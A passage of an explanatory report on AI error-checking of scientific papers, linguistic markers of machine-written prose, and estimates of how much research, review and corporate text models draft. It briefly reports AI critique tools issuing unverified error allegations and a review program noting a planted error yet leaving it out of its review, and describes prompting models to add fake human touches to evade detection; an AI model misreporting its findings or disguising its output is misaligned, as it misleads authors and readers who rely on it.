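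The fourth item is a different kind of allegation, that a 2018 method for simulating exploding stars does not conserve momentum exactly, although its authors say it does. A physicist can test this by adding up the momentum that the formula gives to the surrounding gas.

Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are Claude's own, and that people are now spending their time correcting the AI. Torrey checked only a few items, on papers he already knew, so we cannot estimate from his checks what share of the list is wrong. But if the first item is wrong, the 872 errors are only alleged, and nobody yet knows how many are real.

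### Minutes to write, hours to answer

Checking criticisms is slow even for specialists. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on 109 assessments of whole papers, or 4.3 hours per assessment. An assessment covered about 35 criticisms, so each criticism took roughly seven minutes, including a share of the time spent reading the paper. This is probably the best available measurement, although it covers human criticisms as well as machine ones, and the scientists only had to rate each point. An author who answers in print must also find the evidence, write the reply and get the co-authors to agree to it.

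Checking the 872 astrophysics allegations would take about 2,800 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, because they are spread over 659 papers and someone has to spend 4.3 hours reading each one. Allowing only seven minutes per allegation gives a total of about 100 hours, which is too low because it leaves out this reading.

AI can look for errors in a paper cheaply. Nature reported that the Black Spatula Project, which does this, spends between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper. About 10% of the errors its system reported were false alarms. lennxa, in *ai checks papers for errors*, quotes these figures and considers the false alarms a small problem because the project needs only to do more good than harm. That view is fair for a project that has experts check each alleged error, although its founder, Steve Newman, calls finding those experts its greatest bottleneck. A person who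 sends an unchecked letter leaves the checking to the paper's authors.

The imbalance would remain even if models made no mistakes. The authors would still have to read every letter to confirm it was correct, then decide whether the flaw was worth a correction. The price of finding errors is also still falling. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) estimate in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the cheapest way to find half of the errors in a set of economics papers became about 90 times cheaper in a year.

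### When the criticism is right

Model feedback often agrees with expert feedback. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 30.9% of GPT-4's comments on papers from *Nature* journals overlapped with those of human reviewers, about the same as the overlap between two humans. In a survey of 308 researchers, 57.4% found such feedback helpful. The newer models in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues overlapped with human reviewers to a similar degree. A single model raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, compared with 25.8% for a second human. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and 81.8% of those were correct.

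Models have also become far better at finding errors. In May 2025, no model found more than about 21% of the 91 errors in the test *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, all real mistakes that had led to a correction or retraction. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott planted single errors in economics papers and found that the best models caught about 30% in early 2025, while OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught a record 99% in July 2026. Gomenyuk (2026), on the Russian science site N + 1, reports that models also beat people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 99%.

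Other 2026 results are much lower. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested reviewing programs on 115 papers with one planted error each, and they mentioned the error in only 15% to 27% of cases. The programs used weaker models, but they also had a different task, which was to write general reviews. A detection counted only if the review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses, and in some cases a program recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the review. A person who asks for a critique may therefore get a list of minor complaints from a model that could have found the real mistake if asked to look for it.

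The 99% figure also comes from papers known to contain an error. It measures how many errors a model catches, but not how many it would report in a sound paper, and sound papers are the most likely to receive off-target rebuttals. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured false alarms separately, with an older model, and found that detection became less reliable when a paper had several errors.

Some of the clearest successes are in mathematics. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper, which contained a calculation he had wondered about for some time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol flagged an incorrect description of certain functions in the proof of Theorem 17.

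In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports results from a search for counterexamples in 793 papers that had not yet been refereed. A central claim needed reworking in 5.95% of the 656 papers from before August 2026, compared with 1.46% of the 137 papers from August and September. Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which could explain the fall. However, the later figure represents only two papers, and the earlier rate would have predicted about eight.

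A mathematician can follow a proof and see whether an alleged gap is there. Similarly, the objection to Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles held up because anyone can test whether a puzzle has a solution. But whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgment, so a model can dispute it indefinitely. Kong and colleagues likewise found AI most dependable on structured research tasks whose answers someone can check externally.

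Access to the full source also matters. GPT-5.2 read the code behind a paper on using neural networks to describe electrons and noticed that the paper's formula and its algorithm did not clearly agree. No other reviewer, human or machine, had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long. The scientists praised this kind of work in 28 comments. An author who receives such a criticism can check it in the same file.

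Someone who knows the subject still has to check the criticism before it goes out. Castillo-Ramirez did so for five alleged mistakes, which is manageable. Checking 872 would take far more work, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found models' confidence scores too unreliable to use for deciding which ones can skip human review.

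## Which marks of style point to machine drafting or editing?

Familiar wording often leads readers to suspect that a machine wrote a text before they have checked any of its claims. A marker is a word, construction or layout habit that is more common in machine-written prose than in human prose. Some markers are close to proof that a model was involved and others are almost no evidence, but none of them shows whether an argument is right.

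Wikipedia's volunteers keep a long list of signs of AI writing, with examples from real articles. They warn that people also write this way, since models learned from human prose, including Wikipedia.

### Leftovers of the chat

A chatbot usually adds conversational text around its answer, and a careless writer pastes that in too. Scientific American found a paper in the Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* containing the words "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". In July 2026 someone posted a comment on Wikipedia that began by offering several "neutral, Wikipedia-style paraphrases", with one labelled "Recommended" and another "More formal".

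Searching for such phrases also turns up papers that no chatbot helped write. Scientific American searched for "as of my last knowledge update", a phrase chatbots use to warn that their information may be out of date. It appeared once in 2020 and 136 times in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can hardly explain all of those uses. The search also could not exclude papers about language models, which may have quoted the phrase.

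Chatbots can also leave traces in formatting. They use Markdown, a notation in which asterisks produce bold type and hash signs produce headings. Wikipedia uses a different notation, so the asterisks stay visible there, and in October 2026 its editors listed Markdown among the most common signs of new machine-written text. The same asterisks would be weak evidence of machine writing on a programmer's blog, because programmers type Markdown by hand.

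A leftover shows that someone pasted in a model's output without reading it carefully, but not how much of the remaining text came from the model.

### Favoured words

The best evidence on vocabulary comes from medical research. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to estimate deaths in a pandemic. They calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in each year, using 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They then extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the expected share with the actual one.

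"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many, and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. For common words, the difference between the actual and expected shares of abstracts is more useful than the ratio. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and the share containing "crucial" was 3.7 points higher.

Vocabulary also changes when researchers take up new subjects. "Zika" appeared 40 times as often as expected in 2017, and the coronavirus pandemic brought in dozens of new words, but those were mostly nouns naming what the papers were about. New subjects don't explain the increased use of words such as "underscores" in 2024. Of the 454 words with excess use that year, 379 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

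*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) connects the words to a model more directly. It compares 10,000 abstracts from 2020 with counterparts that ChatGPT-3.5 generated for the study, and identifies words that ChatGPT overused and that had also become more common in published papers without an obvious reason.

A word that language models overuse is most noticeable in kinds of text where people rarely use it. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and in 23% of its passages. The word would stand out in a television script or an academic article, but not in a novel.

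### Grammar

Reinhart and colleagues focused mainly on sentence structure. They collected human texts of many kinds, from podcast transcripts and fiction to news and academic writing, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and prompted each to write 500 more words in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the human author's second passage, using 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. The main comparison covered 8,290 texts.

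The largest difference was in present participial clauses, which use an "-ing" verb to attach an action to a sentence. This sentence by GPT-4o has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o used such clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. For example, "the identification of discrepancies" has two nominalizations, where "we found errors" would do.

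GPT-4o used the passive voice without a named agent, as in "mistakes were made", about half as often as people did, contrary to popular belief.

The main stylistic marks persist in newer models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports more participial clauses and nominalizations than in human text for every model and type of writing tested, except the Qwen models in one collection of stories. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models also use more negations and fewer simple conjunctions in scientific prose.

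Editing leaves many of the same traces as drafting. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared essays revised by people with essays revised by models. Even when the models made minimal edits, they used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. People revising their own work typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Wikipedia's editors have noticed that models asked to copy-edit an article replace "is" with "serves as" and "has" with "features".

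Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a model drafted a letter or only polished it. Models asked to improve a text tend to remove dates, so an author whose draft gave the date of a trial should check that the polished version still includes it.

### Rhetoric and layout

The best-known rhetorical marker is a contrast that rejects one description to offer a grander one, as in "it's not just a tool, it's a partner". It often corrects a mistake that no reader had made. Wikipedia's editors list several forms, including the reversed "Y rather than X", which they find particularly common in recent model output. They also list groups of three adjectives or phrases, which can make a thin analysis look complete.

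Another mark is a claim that the subject is important. A draft Wikipedia article about an early aircraft engine said that the engine had seen little use but added that it "contributes to the broader history of early aviation engineering". In a letter or company statement, the claim often appears as a moral in the last sentence.

Văduva and colleagues had a language model score 7,772 peer reviews on eight markers, including excessive balance and predictable criticism. Repetition and the absence of personal signals such as "I think" best predicted machine writing. However, the human reviews all dated from 2016 and 2017, so part of the difference may reflect changes in how people write reviews.

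Punctuation and layout are easier to count. An article from McGill University cites an independent researcher, Freeburg, who found that GPT-4.1 used em dashes 3.28 times as often as people in standard essays, and that instructions to avoid them had almost no effect. Wikipedia's list also includes headings with every main word capitalised, heavy use of bold type, and bullet points that each open with a bold label and a colon.

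The closest thing to a count of such phrases in company statements is a count across web pages in general. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English-language pages. By the first half of 2026, the "not just X, it's Y" contrast was nearly three times as common as in early 2023, but it was still rare, at about 2.4 uses per 10,000 words. At that rate, a reader would find about one example in every eight or nine 500-word statements.

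### Why models write this way

Pew's researchers point out that journalists and academics use many em dashes, and that models' training data may contain too much of their writing. But copying training text cannot be the main cause of the models' vocabulary and grammar. Reinhart and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The base models of Meta's Llama 3 used most features at rates close to human ones. The instruction-tuned versions did not, and making the model larger didn't bring it closer to human prose.

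The style therefore seems to come from something in the later training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters slightly favour answers that sound polished, training can make every answer sound that way. Reinhart and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that the tasks used in training, such as summarising, could favour dense prose. Developers don't publish enough about their methods to settle the question.

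Some journalists, including Alex Hern of *The Economist*, have argued that workers in Africa helped to shape chatbots' answers by rating them, and that "delve" is more common in African English. Their theory fits the finding that the style appears in later training. But it would explain "delve" better than it explains em dashes or "tapestry", and a word's popularity in a region doesn't show that raters there rewarded it.

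According to Wikipedia's editors, the tone is inflated because models drift towards statements that would suit many subjects. A model may replace an unusual fact, such as someone's invention of the first train-coupling device, with praise for a "revolutionary titan of industry". The same tendency could produce the all-purpose criticisms in machine-drafted letters.

Models also differ in style. Grok, for example, overuses "causal" and "empirical", according to Wikipedia's editors. Scientific American has described chatbots as having idiolects, the term linguists use for one person's way of speaking. One suggested cause is that a model primes itself, so using a word once may make it more likely to use that word again.

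### What a marker is worth

Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of machine-written texts and 2% of human ones. Finding the phrase in a text multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by 20/2, or ten, where the odds are the number of machine texts for each human text.

Whether a phrase is good grounds for suspecting that a letter is machine-written depends on how common machine-written letters are. If one letter in five is machine-written, the odds for a letter picked at random are 1 to 4. A phrase that is ten times as common in machine-written letters as in others raises those odds to 10 to 4, which is a probability of 71%. If only one letter in 50 is machine-written, the odds start at 1 to 49, and the same phrase raises them to 10 to 49, or 17%.

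The absence of a marker is usually much weaker evidence than its presence. Here 80% of machine texts and 98% of human texts lack the phrase, so its absence multiplies the odds of machine writing by only 0.82. "Tapestry" is an extreme case. If GPT-4o and people each used it at most once per passage, the figures from Reinhart and colleagues imply that it appeared in about 0.15% of human passages. Its presence would have multiplied the odds of GPT-4o by about 150, but its absence would have lowered them only slightly, because 77% of GPT-4o's passages also lacked it.

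Multiplying the effects of several markers can overstate the evidence when the markers tend to occur together. Suppose that a second phrase also appears in 20% of machine texts and 2% of human ones. If the two phrases occurred independently within each group, 4% of machine texts and 0.04% of human texts would contain both, and finding both would multiply the odds of machine writing by 100. But people who write "intricate" may also tend to write "interplay". If half of the texts with the first phrase also contain the second, in both groups, then 10% of machine texts and 1% of human texts contain both. Finding both then multiplies the odds by ten, the same as finding one.

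Multiplying can also understate the evidence. If the phrases cluster in machine texts but are independent in human ones, the pair occurs in 10% of machine texts and 0.04% of human ones, so finding both raises the odds of machine writing 250-fold. Wikipedia's editors report that favoured words do tend to appear together in machine text. But measuring the strength of this evidence requires counting how often the same cluster appears in human writing of the same kind.

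Kobak and colleagues avoided the problem by treating a group of words as a single marker. They counted abstracts that contained at least one of ten common words, such as "crucial", "insights" and "notably", so an abstract with six of them counted once. This method works for measuring model use across a whole literature, but the researchers state that it cannot identify individual abstracts that a model has processed.

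### A company reply, annotated

Imagine that a newspaper reports faulty meters at a water company and asks when the company found out. The company sends this reply, invented here as an illustration:

> Thank you for raising this important issue. Your article underscores a crucial challenge, not just for Northvale Water but for the entire industry. Following the identification of discrepancies in 312 meters, we launched a comprehensive review — reinforcing our commitment to accuracy, transparency and trust.
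>
> **Customer support:** Affected households will receive assistance throughout the resolution process.
>
> Ultimately, trust begins with listening.

| Passage | Marker | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "underscores a crucial challenge" | Favoured words | Moderate in 2024, weaker now |
| "not just for Northvale Water but for the entire industry" | Contrast | Weak to moderate, since speechwriters have long used it |
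| "Following the identification of discrepancies" | Nouns made from verbs | Weak, since lawyers write like this |
| The dash after "review" | Punctuation | Weak |
| "reinforcing our commitment" | Trailing participial clause | Moderate |
| "accuracy, transparency and trust" | Group of three | Weak |
| "Customer support:" in bold | Bold lead-in | Moderate in a letter, weak on a web page |
| "Ultimately, trust begins with listening" | Closing moral | Weak to moderate |
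| "312 meters" | Specific detail | Slight evidence that a person supplied some facts |

These ratings are judgements, because the available counts come from abstracts, essays and web pages rather than rebuttals. The table omits thanking a journalist for raising an issue, since press offices did that long before chatbots existed.

If each of the eight suspicious features tripled the odds of machine drafting, multiplying them all would raise the odds more than 6,500 times. That would be absurd, because most of the eight are common in ordinary public relations prose, and a press officer who writes one of them is likely to write the others. It would be better to compare the text with the company's statements from before ChatGPT's release. If its replies in 2019 read the same way, the features are very weak evidence. A change from plain prose within a month would be more suspicious, although a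 new press officer could also cause it.

The reply contains no text left over from a chat with a model, which would have been stronger evidence than everything in the table. Its main defect is that it omits when the company learned of the faults. A person could have evaded the question in the same way, and a model could have answered it if given the date and told to include it.

### How well readers recognise machine prose

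Most people are bad at telling machine text from human text without practice. Wikipedia's advice page cites a 2025 study in which people did no better than chance. In another study, on German theses, readers recognised 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones, when guessing would give 50%.

Regular users of chatbots can do far better. In a 2025 preprint, Russell and colleagues gave nine readers articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and asked which were which. The four who rarely or never used chatbots did about as well as chance. The other five used them almost every day at work, and their collective verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

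That figure describes a group vote. According to Wikipedia's page, the expert readers caught 90% of machine texts and mistook 3.3% of human texts for machine writing. With 150 articles of each kind, those rates would produce about 20 errors, so they must describe individual readers. Voting removes most of the errors if different readers make different ones. If five independent readers each miss one machine text in ten, their majority vote would miss fewer than one in a hundred.

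An editor reading alone should therefore expect results closer to the individual rates, and only if they have had enough practice. As with a detector, wrong accusations could outnumber correct ones if machine-written texts were rare. Five people are also a small sample of chatbot users. They had to separate human articles from machine ones, which is easier than deciding whether a model drafted a letter or only polished it.

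Knowledge of language may help less in recognizing machine text than exposure to chatbots. The linguist Emily Bender told Axios in *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that she tries not to read synthetic text, but people often send her something "and I won't know".

### Why markers age

The word "delve" became famous as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024. Scientific American counted 349 uses in the PubMed database in 2020, 2,847 in 2023, and 2,630 in 2024 by the time it published its article, well before the end of the year. According to Wikipedia's editors, the word became less frequent later in 2024 and dropped off sharply in 2025. Yearly figures can hide a decline that begins partway through the year, and "delves" still has the 28-fold excess in the 2024 data from Kobak and colleagues.

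Wikipedia's editors now group the words that language models favour by period. Their list for 2023 to mid-2024 has 19 entries, including "delve", "tapestry" and "intricate". The general list for mid-2025 to mid-2026 contains only "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing". Since mid-2026, when GPT-6 became common, the editors have noticed plainer words such as "quietly", "steady", "practical" and "matters", in short sentences with more full stops and commas. A reader who learned the signs in 2024 might mistake such prose for human writing.

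In Pew's counts, the markers don't all change together. An Oxford comma is the comma before "and" in a list. The vocabulary row covers 27 words and phrases, including "delve" and ordinary words such as "key" and "significant".

| Uses per 10,000 words on web pages | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
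| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Between the last two periods, the listed vocabulary fell by 8% and the contrast by 13%, while em dashes rose by 30%. The share of pages that Pew's detector flagged was still growing, so the declines probably aren't due to less machine writing. However, they reflect only one half-year's change and could reverse.

Some of these shifts come from new model releases, and others from writers deleting words that have become notorious. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing unnatural words in a model's output and removing them. If so, a reader who relies on a word list will catch a larger share of second-language writers than of native speakers, even when both groups use models equally.

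A writer can also give the list of markers to the model. Văduva and colleagues did this for half of their machine-written reviews, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to avoid section headings, to refer to particular pages, and to add remarks such as "after reading this twice". That phrase is now weaker evidence of a human reader. Wikipedia's editors ask people not to simply edit out the markers, because any invented sources or bias would remain and become harder to find.

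People have also started to sound more like the models. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes research by Yakura and colleagues on hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks. Words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", abruptly became more common in spontaneous English speech after its release. People don't use a chatbot to edit spontaneous speech, so at least some of the speakers had probably picked up the words. Morteza Dehghani, a professor at the University of Southern California, told Axios that even people who don't use the models begin to imitate their prose because it seems powerful and influential. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct use, but their method cannot separate the two.

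Both trends weaken a marker. If the human rate of the phrase in the earlier example rises from 2% to 5%, finding the phrase multiplies the odds by four instead of ten. If the machine rate then falls from 20% to 5%, finding it leaves the odds unchanged.

Software that combines many features can also be unreliable. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on grammar. The classifiers usually separated one model's text from human text with 93–98% accuracy, but they were significantly less accurate on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5. Saha and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the style of peer reviews failed on reviews by language models whose text was not in the training data.

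## How much scientific and corporate writing is drafted with language models?

Researchers can estimate how many of 10,000 letters a model wrote, without identifying which ones, by measuring how often a word such as "intricate" appears in them. The word is weak evidence about who wrote any one letter. But if people use it at one known rate and models use it at a higher one, the rate in a mixed collection will fall between the two, and the larger the share of letters written by models, the closer it will be to their rate.

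### Estimating a share without judging any text

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, turned this idea into a method for peer reviews. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT review papers with the same instructions, and measured how often each adjective appeared in the human and machine reviews.

A simplified version uses two adjectives and invented rates. Suppose "commendable" appears in 10% of human reviews and 50% of machine reviews, and "wrong" appears in 40% of human reviews and 20% of machine reviews. If the words occur independently, the chance that a review contains "commendable" but not "wrong" is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%, for a human review and 0.50 × 0.80, or 40%, for a machine review. The last three columns give the expected number of reviews of each kind per 1,000, depending on the share written by machine.

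| Adjectives in the review | Human reviews | Machine reviews | 10% machine | 20% machine | 30% machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | 10% | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Only "commendable" | 6% | 40% | 94 | 128 | 162 |
| Only "wrong" | 36% | 10% | 334 | 308 | 282 |
| Neither | 54% | 40% | 526 | 512 | 498 |

Each expected count is the total number of reviews multiplied by (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the machine share, P is the chance of that combination in a human review and Q is the chance in a machine review. For "commendable" alone at a 20% machine share, the formula gives 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 40% = 12.8%, or 128 of 1,000 reviews.

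Suppose a conference receives 1,000 reviews and finds 52, 128, 308 and 512 of the four kinds, exactly matching the 20% column. Real counts rarely match a column exactly, so the method calculates how probable the full set of reviews would be at each possible α and selects the α that makes it most probable. Here the set is more than 1,000 times as probable at 20% as at 10%, and about 250 times as probable at 20% as at 30%.

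The same example shows why the method can't identify individual reviews. The most suspicious group is the 128 reviews with only "commendable", and humans wrote 48 of them. An editor who accused all 128 reviewers would be wrong about 48 of them and would miss 120 of the 200 machine reviews, even though the estimated total of 200 is correct.

A larger collection reduces the error due to chance. With 1,000 reviews, the estimate could easily be five or six percentage points too high or too low, but with 100,000 the margin is about half a point. A larger collection doesn't correct the error caused by wrong reference rates. If people had started using "commendable" in 15% of their reviews, an estimate based on that word alone would put the machine share at 12.5%, even if none of the reviews contained machine text.

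The real method uses all adjectives except technical terms. It analyzes sentences rather than whole reviews because sentences gave slightly better results. Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures with a known share of machine text, from 0 to 25%, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of that share. Reviews that ChatGPT had only proofread barely raised the estimate, but those it had expanded from a human outline counted as machine text.

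### Excess words and detector flags

The simpler method of counting excess words, which Kobak and colleagues used on biomedical abstracts, gives a minimum for the share of texts written with a model's help. In the toy pile, 180 reviews contain "commendable", and we would expect 100 if people had written them all. If nothing else caused the rise, the 80 extra reviews show that a model helped write at least 8% of the pile. The true share is 20%, because half of the 200 machine reviews lack the word, and people would have used it in 20 of the other 100 anyway. Kobak and colleagues' minimum for 2024 was 13.5% of abstracts.

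Researchers can also run a detector on every text and count the flags. A crude detector might flag any review that contains "commendable" but not "wrong". If it catches 40% of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 6% of human ones, it will flag 12.8% of the pile, which is below the true share of 20%. The Rogan–Gladen adjustment uses both rates to correct the count: (12.8 − 6) / (40 − 6) = 20%. The result is only as accurate as the error rates used, and these can differ from one kind of text to another.

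### Papers and abstracts

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied both the mixture method and the detector Pangram to computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. For ordinary research papers from 2025, the estimated share of LLM-generated writing was 18.9% with the mixture method and 23.3% with Pangram. The shares were higher for surveys and position papers, at 28.2% and 43.3%.

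The mixture method needed correcting first because it attributed 13.1% of surveys and position papers from 2020–2022 to a language model, although almost all of them predate ChatGPT. The figure for ordinary papers was 1.9%. Pangram flagged no papers of either kind.

These estimates come from titles and abstracts. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of those papers, so many authors may use a model for the abstract but not for most of the paper. Elazar and Antoniak did not check the full text of papers whose abstracts were not flagged, and some of those could have machine-written sections.

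Medicine had a lower share in early 2025. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in *JAMA Network Open* as of March 2025, compared with 0–2.2% per month before chatbots became popular. Invited commentaries, the publication type in these counts closest to letters to the editor, had the highest share. The surge of letters from suddenly prolific authors can't be used to estimate a share, because Chaccour and colleagues ran a detector on the work of only one of those authors.

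The newest figures are higher. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, puts AI writing at 25–50% of economics working papers in summer 2026. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, ran a detector on one proof and one prose passage from each paper in a monthly arXiv sample. In mathematics papers from August 2026, it flagged 23.1% of the prose passages and 17.6% of the proofs. It flagged fewer than one passage in 10,000 from 2018, 2019 and 2021, so false alarms on text written without AI can explain almost none of the rise.

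### What rose by 42%

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the leading management journal *Organization Science*, found that the number of submissions to the journal rose 42% from the period January 2022 to November 2023 to the period January 2024 to November 2025. ChatGPT was already available for a year of the earlier period, so this isn't a clean comparison of before and after its release. In May 2026 the Indian news site Rediff, in *AI Impact* (2026), misreported the 42% as the rise in the use of AI in submissions since ChatGPT's release.

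AI use rose by far more than 42% because it started near zero. By February 2026, most submitted abstracts had a Pangram score of at least 15%, the threshold at which Gartenberg and colleagues count a text as containing some AI writing. They attribute nearly all of the growth in submissions to these texts.

Most published articles, by contrast, score below 15%. Editors rejected about 70% of submissions that scored above 70% without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those in the lowest band. A count of published articles can therefore greatly understate how much machine-written text a journal receives.

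### Peer reviews

Conference reviews have the longest series of estimates, but the estimates don't all count the same thing.

| Reviews | What the figure counts | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL 2023 (robotics) | Sentences | Mixture | 6.5% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | Sentences | Mixture | 9.1% |
| EMNLP 2023 (language processing) | Sentences | Mixture | 16.9% |
| ICLR 2024 | Sentences | Mixture | 10.6% |
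| ICLR 2024 | Reviews | GPTZero | At least 15.8% |
| ICLR, 2025 | Reviews | Detector trained on older reviews | About 20% |
| *Nature Communications*, 2025 | Reviews | Detector trained on older reviews | About 12% |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews | Pangram | 21% |
| *Organization Science*, early 2026 | Reviews scoring 15% or more | Pangram | Over 30% |

The mixture estimates are from Liang and colleagues, who found 1.6–2.4% at the three conferences for which they had reviews from before ChatGPT. They found no significant rise at 15 *Nature* journals after ChatGPT's release. By 2025, the share at one of those journals had reached about 12%, according to a study cited by Văduva and colleagues.

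The two figures for ICLR 2024 can both be right, because one measures the share of text and the other counts reviews. A review in which a model wrote half the sentences adds half a review to the first and a whole review to the second. Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gen-Review* that nobody knows which ICLR reviews involved a model, or whether it wrote them or only improved them. No one can therefore check either figure directly.

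Pangram announced that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully machine-written. Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement, since detectors can classify AI-polished and mixed text as fully machine-written. The 21% is better read as an estimate of the share of reviews with substantial machine wording.

Liang and colleagues also found a higher machine share in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews whose writers reported little confidence, and among reviewers who replied less during the discussion with authors. An author who answers a machine-drafted review may therefore be less likely to get a response. These are correlations, and an overworked reviewer might both use a model and skip the discussion.

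### Companies and institutions

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the mixture method to 537,413 company press releases and several other kinds of text. It estimates the share of text that a model wrote or substantially changed.

| Text | Latest date | Machine share |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% |
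| Press releases on PRNewswire | September 2024 | About 16% |
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | August 2024 | 17.7% |
| Press releases by UN country teams | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% |
| Job advertisements by small firms on LinkedIn | October 2023 | 5–10% |
| All job advertisements on LinkedIn | October 2023 | 3–4% |

The method attributed 2–3% of press release text to models even before ChatGPT existed, so the true shares may be slightly lower. PRNewswire generally serves larger companies, and those with their own press offices may have less need of a chatbot. Younger and smaller firms also used models more in their job advertisements.

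Stock analysts increasingly use language models to draft and edit their research reports. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, ran a detector on more than 36,000 reports from top brokerage firms in 2023 and 2024. Reports with machine-written text focused more on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. After analysts started using models, they became more likely to recommend companies with high ESG scores. When language models were given a survey for fund managers, their answers predicted better returns from companies with strong environmental and social records than the human managers' answers did. A model may therefore influence an analyst's opinion as well as the wording of a report, although these analysts may have been changing their views for other reasons.

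The evidence on other corporate writing is thinner. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) cites an estimate that models generated 10.86% of articles on the blogs of 246 Fortune 500 companies, but warns that some of the writers may only have used models to polish their own text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions informal analyses that found machine-generated text in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls but little sign of it in filings to the US securities regulator. Lawyers review those filings closely and companies reuse much of the wording each year, which leaves less opportunity to use a model. No comparable estimate exists for executives' posts, so it is hard to say whether David Sacks's flagged reply to Dario Amodei was typical.

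### Web pages

The broadest estimate covers the public web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed more than five million pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

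The researchers used two detectors and corrected for their errors using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022. The correction was needed because the detectors flagged a substantial share of pages as machine-written even before chatbots were common. One detector, an open version of Pangram, raised fewer false alarms than the other on government and university pages but more on .com pages.

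The share was highest, at 27.5%, on sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, and was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites. It was higher on .com pages than on government or university pages, even after the researchers allowed for differences in language, length and links. The 24% covers all pages online at the time, including old ones, so the share among newly written pages is probably higher.

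### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how much text is written with language models can vary fourfold depending on the detection threshold. Of the 4,715 abstracts that *Organization Science* received after ChatGPT's release, 10% scored above 70% on Pangram, 25% scored above 30%, and 42% scored above 15%. The first figure is more suitable for estimating how many abstracts a model mostly wrote, and the last for estimating how many show any sign of a model.

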